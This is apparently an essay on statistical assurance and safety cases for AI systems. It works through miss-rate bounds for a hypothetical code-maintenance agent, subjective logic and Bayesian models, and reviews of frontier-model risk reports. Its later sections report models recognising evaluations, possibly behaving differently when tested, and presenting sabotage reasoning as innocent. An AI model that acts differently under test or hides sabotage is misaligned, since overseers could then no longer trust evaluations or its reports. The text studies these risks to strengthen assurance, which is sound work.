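Suppose the company tries 300 unfamiliar code bases and the detector flags them all. If the true miss rate were p and the trials were independent, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The company can therefore state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1%. When there are no misses, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. One miss in 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

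The result applies only to the kinds of shift the company tested. If the 300 code bases consist of 50 from each of six kinds, the limit of 1% covers the six kinds combined, in those proportions. The limit for any one kind is 5.8%, because each kind was tested in only 50 trials.

Untested kinds of code base can matter much more than statistical error. Suppose one in five future unfamiliar code bases is of a kind nobody thought to test, and the detector misses all of these. The overall miss rate could then be 0.8 × 1% + 20% = 20.8%, even though the calculation from the 300 trials was correct.

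### Error probabilities and doubt about assumptions

Three different numbers can easily get mixed up in such an argument. Two of them are the false-alarm rate α and the error probability δ, which allows for an unlucky sample when the assumptions hold. The third, q, is the developer's own probability that the assumptions fail. If we treat δ as the probability that the claim is false given that the assumptions hold, then

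P(claim is false) ≤ q + (1 − q)δ.

With δ = 5% and q = 20%, this is 24%. If the company increases its 300 trials to 688 and still finds no misses, δ for the 1% limit falls to 0.1%, but the total only falls to about 20%, because more data of the same kind don't reduce q. To reduce q, the company has to investigate the assumptions, for example by asking maintainers which of their code bases the testers would never have thought of.

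There are several ways to express this second kind of doubt. Herd and Heinemann use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a statement into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, adding up to 1. After r successes and s failures, with the usual setting,

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

For 300 successes, b is 0.993 and u is 0.007. These values depend only on the amount of data. Herd and Heinemann add uncertainty by hand to represent doubt about the data's quality. If the company moves a fifth of its belief into uncertainty, b becomes 0.795 and u becomes 0.205. Turning this into one probability requires a base rate, which is a guess at how likely the statement is without any evidence. A base rate of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.90, and a base rate of 0.9 gives 0.98, so the result depends noticeably on a number that does not come from the trials.

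People using subjective logic can also confuse a success rate with belief in a claim. In Herd and Heinemann's example, a traffic cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.7%. The formula gives a belief of 0.956, which they attach to a claim about the model's performance. But on the same data, a claim that the detector finds at least 90% of such cones is almost certainly true and a claim that it finds at least 99% is almost certainly false, so the belief should depend on the rate the claim requires.

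Their method is more attractive for monitoring. When an indicator crosses its threshold during operation, an update rule immediately moves belief to disbelief. The rule is deliberately harsher than the ordinary rules of probability, so an engineer can use the result as a warning but not as the probability that the claim is true.

Bayesian reliability models start from a prior distribution over the failure rate and update it as results come in. With a uniform prior and 300 successes with no failures, the probability that the miss rate is below 1% is about 95%, and the probability that it is below 0.5% is about 78%. Unlike the formula for belief, these models give a stricter claim a lower probability.

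The result also depends on how people will use the system. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues) therefore includes an operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input in real use. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate estimate for each situation, such as rain at night, and weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs.

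This can change the estimate considerably. Suppose 290 of the company's 300 trials used an unfamiliar programming language and 10 used an unfamiliar build system, again without a miss. With uniform priors, the expected miss rates are 0.34% and 8.3%. If the two situations are equally common in practice, the average expected miss rate is 4.3%, whereas pooling all 300 trials gives 0.33%. The method still assumes that results within each situation are exchangeable. Dividing the trials more finely makes that assumption more plausible but leaves less data for each situation. No division provides data on a situation the developer forgot.

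Qualitative defeaters require no probabilities. The company writes down each reason why a step might fail, and either removes it with evidence or leaves it open. Herd and Heinemann object that a qualitative defeater can only refute a claim or leave it unchanged, so a long record of good performance has no direct effect. Eilers and colleagues mention a partial remedy called Baconian probability, which measures confidence by how many of the identified defeaters the company has eliminated. But this count can mislead, because the company could eliminate nine trivial defeaters out of ten and leave open a serious one, such as the testers having chosen the wrong code bases.

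For the maintenance agent, it is probably most useful to combine a Bayesian or binomial calculation for the trials with a list of defeaters for the assumptions. A maintainer can act on a defeater such as "no tests with unusual build systems", but not on a belief of 0.795.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) have begun to write arguments of this kind about catastrophic risks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on safety engineering to criticise the published proposals for concentrating on the decision to deploy and for inferring that a model is safe when the developer's tests find nothing wrong. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development. Tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one part of the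 argument that it is safe.

They also criticise one proposed safety case for supporting a claim about cyberattacks with evidence but no argument connecting the two. The maintenance agent's safety case would have the same fault if the company supported the claim "the agent recognises unfamiliar code" with only the result "no misses in 300 trials". It would lack an argument that the trials resemble future cases, and most of the doubt is about whether they do.

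Feakins and colleagues want developers to consider hazards from the start, for example when they choose training data. Before building a detector for the maintenance agent, developers would restrict its permissions and choose which repositories it may enter. Lee and colleagues agree that work on the case must continue through the system's life, but they doubt that traditional methods are enough, because developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. Even a careful list of hazards written at the start would therefore be incomplete.

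Levy and Perl propose statistical certification in two stages. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. A test then estimates the system's failure rate and compares it with that limit. The test makes small random changes to an input, records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer each time, and fits a normal distribution to these values. It uses the distribution to estimate how often confidence in a wrong answer would cross a threshold.

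Separating the two stages is sensible because choosing an acceptable risk is a political decision. The test is less suited to unfamiliar inputs, since it examines small changes around known ones. Levy and Perl also acknowledge that the values are not always normally distributed, for example when language models are faced with typing errors. If failures are rare, few or no samples contain one, so the estimate depends on the shape of the distribution where there are hardly any data.

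Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of a developer's argument. Its section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) has eight numbered claims, one of which is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". This possibility is described as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" in the headings of four supporting claims, each based on different grounds: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and an alignment assessment.

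Several moderate reasons can together justify a strong conclusion if they can fail separately. Suppose two kinds of evidence would each miss a misaligned model 20% of the time. If they fail independently, both miss it 4% of the time. If both fail exactly when the model recognises that it is being tested, both miss it 20% of the time, and the second kind of evidence adds nothing. The limitations listed in the report include the possibility that such recognition is more common than Anthropic believes.

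Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

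How long a conclusion of low risk lasts depends on the reason for it. If risk is low because a model cannot do enough harm, the conclusion is no longer justified for a more capable model, even if every alignment test gives the same result as before.

### When the model recognises a test

Every statistical argument from test results to deployment assumes that test conditions match deployment in the ways that matter. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, then test runs and real runs are not exchangeable, and a low failure rate in tests does not imply a low rate in deployment.

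By the total-variation bound, the failure rate in deployment can exceed the failure rate in tests by up to the total variation distance between test runs and real runs. This distance is at least the difference between the rates at which the model suspects a test in the two kinds of run. If a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs and 20% of real ones, the distance is at least 0.76. Even if 300 tests without a failure limit the failure rate in tests to 1%, the upper bound for deployment is at least 77%.

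The 20% in this example is invented. If the model also suspected a test in 96% of real runs, its suspicion would not distinguish tests from real use. The 96% figure therefore shows that the model often thinks about evaluations, but the company would need the same measurement from real use to know how well the model can recognise them.

Recognising a test also does no harm if the model's behaviour stays the same. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an internal analysis in which Anthropic examined model activations during automated audits. A judge concluded that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how behaviour changed, or in which direction. The results would be too optimistic if a model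 becomes more cautious in tests, and might be too pessimistic if it treats the test as a game with no consequences.

Apollo Research (2026) is most concerned about models that are capable of deception, because such a model might behave well only while it believes someone is testing it. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but a more capable model may be better at hiding them. In other tests, AISI looked at cases where a model was already reasoning about sabotage and continued with it. Mythos Preview presented its work as innocent despite such reasoning in 65% of these cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

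More realistic tests can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment whose runs none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. This result cannot prove that the test runs and deployment data are exchangeable, because a later model may detect a cue that earlier ones missed, and a model's behavior may depend on a cue that is absent from its answers when it is asked to tell the runs apart.

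Reweighting the test runs doesn't help if, for example, real credentials appear only in deployment. An out-of-distribution detector that uses the credentials as input would flag every deployment run, and one that doesn't would not detect the difference.

Whether the maintenance agent thinks it is in a test does not affect the claims about false alarms and misses in its assurance case, because the scoring program computes the same score for a repository either way. It would affect them if the score came from the agent's stated confidence or its activations. The claim about correct behaviour is the most vulnerable, because it concerns what the agent chooses to do.

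For this claim, the company can take its sample from real use. If experts choose 300 tasks at random after the agent has completed them, the agent cannot have behaved differently on those tasks in particular. The sample then represents all the tasks of that period, whatever the agent believed. The drawbacks are that any harm has already happened, experts may not recognise a well-hidden fault, and the result does not cover the next model. The company could start with tasks where a maintainer approves every change, but the agent might notice when this approval ends.

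### Whether numbers belong in the argument

Dong and colleagues argue that machine learning makes probabilistic claims necessary, because a learned component will always make some errors and no test can cover every input. Levy and Perl add a legal reason: a system can neither pass nor fail unless someone states an acceptable failure rate in advance. Weak evidence is also easier to spot when claims are numerical, since "extensively tested" could describe 50 trials or 30,000, and only the second would support a miss rate of 10⁻⁴.

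Others doubt that numbers can cover a whole system. Herd and colleagues, who favour Bayesian estimates for single components, report that industry usually neither has nor requires complete statistical evidence for an entire system. Safety cases combine figures for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest. A single probability for the whole system would have to include guesses about untested assumptions, and a reader could not tell which part came from data.

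The second view seems right about the top claim, and the first seems right about the claims near the bottom. The company can count false alarms, misses and faulty changes, and should say how many trials it ran and of what kind. It has no similar basis for estimating the probability that its testers overlooked an important kind of code base. METR's verdict on Anthropic's report has no such figure but is still useful, because it gives the reason for believing the risk is low, and anyone can check whether that reason still applies to the next model.
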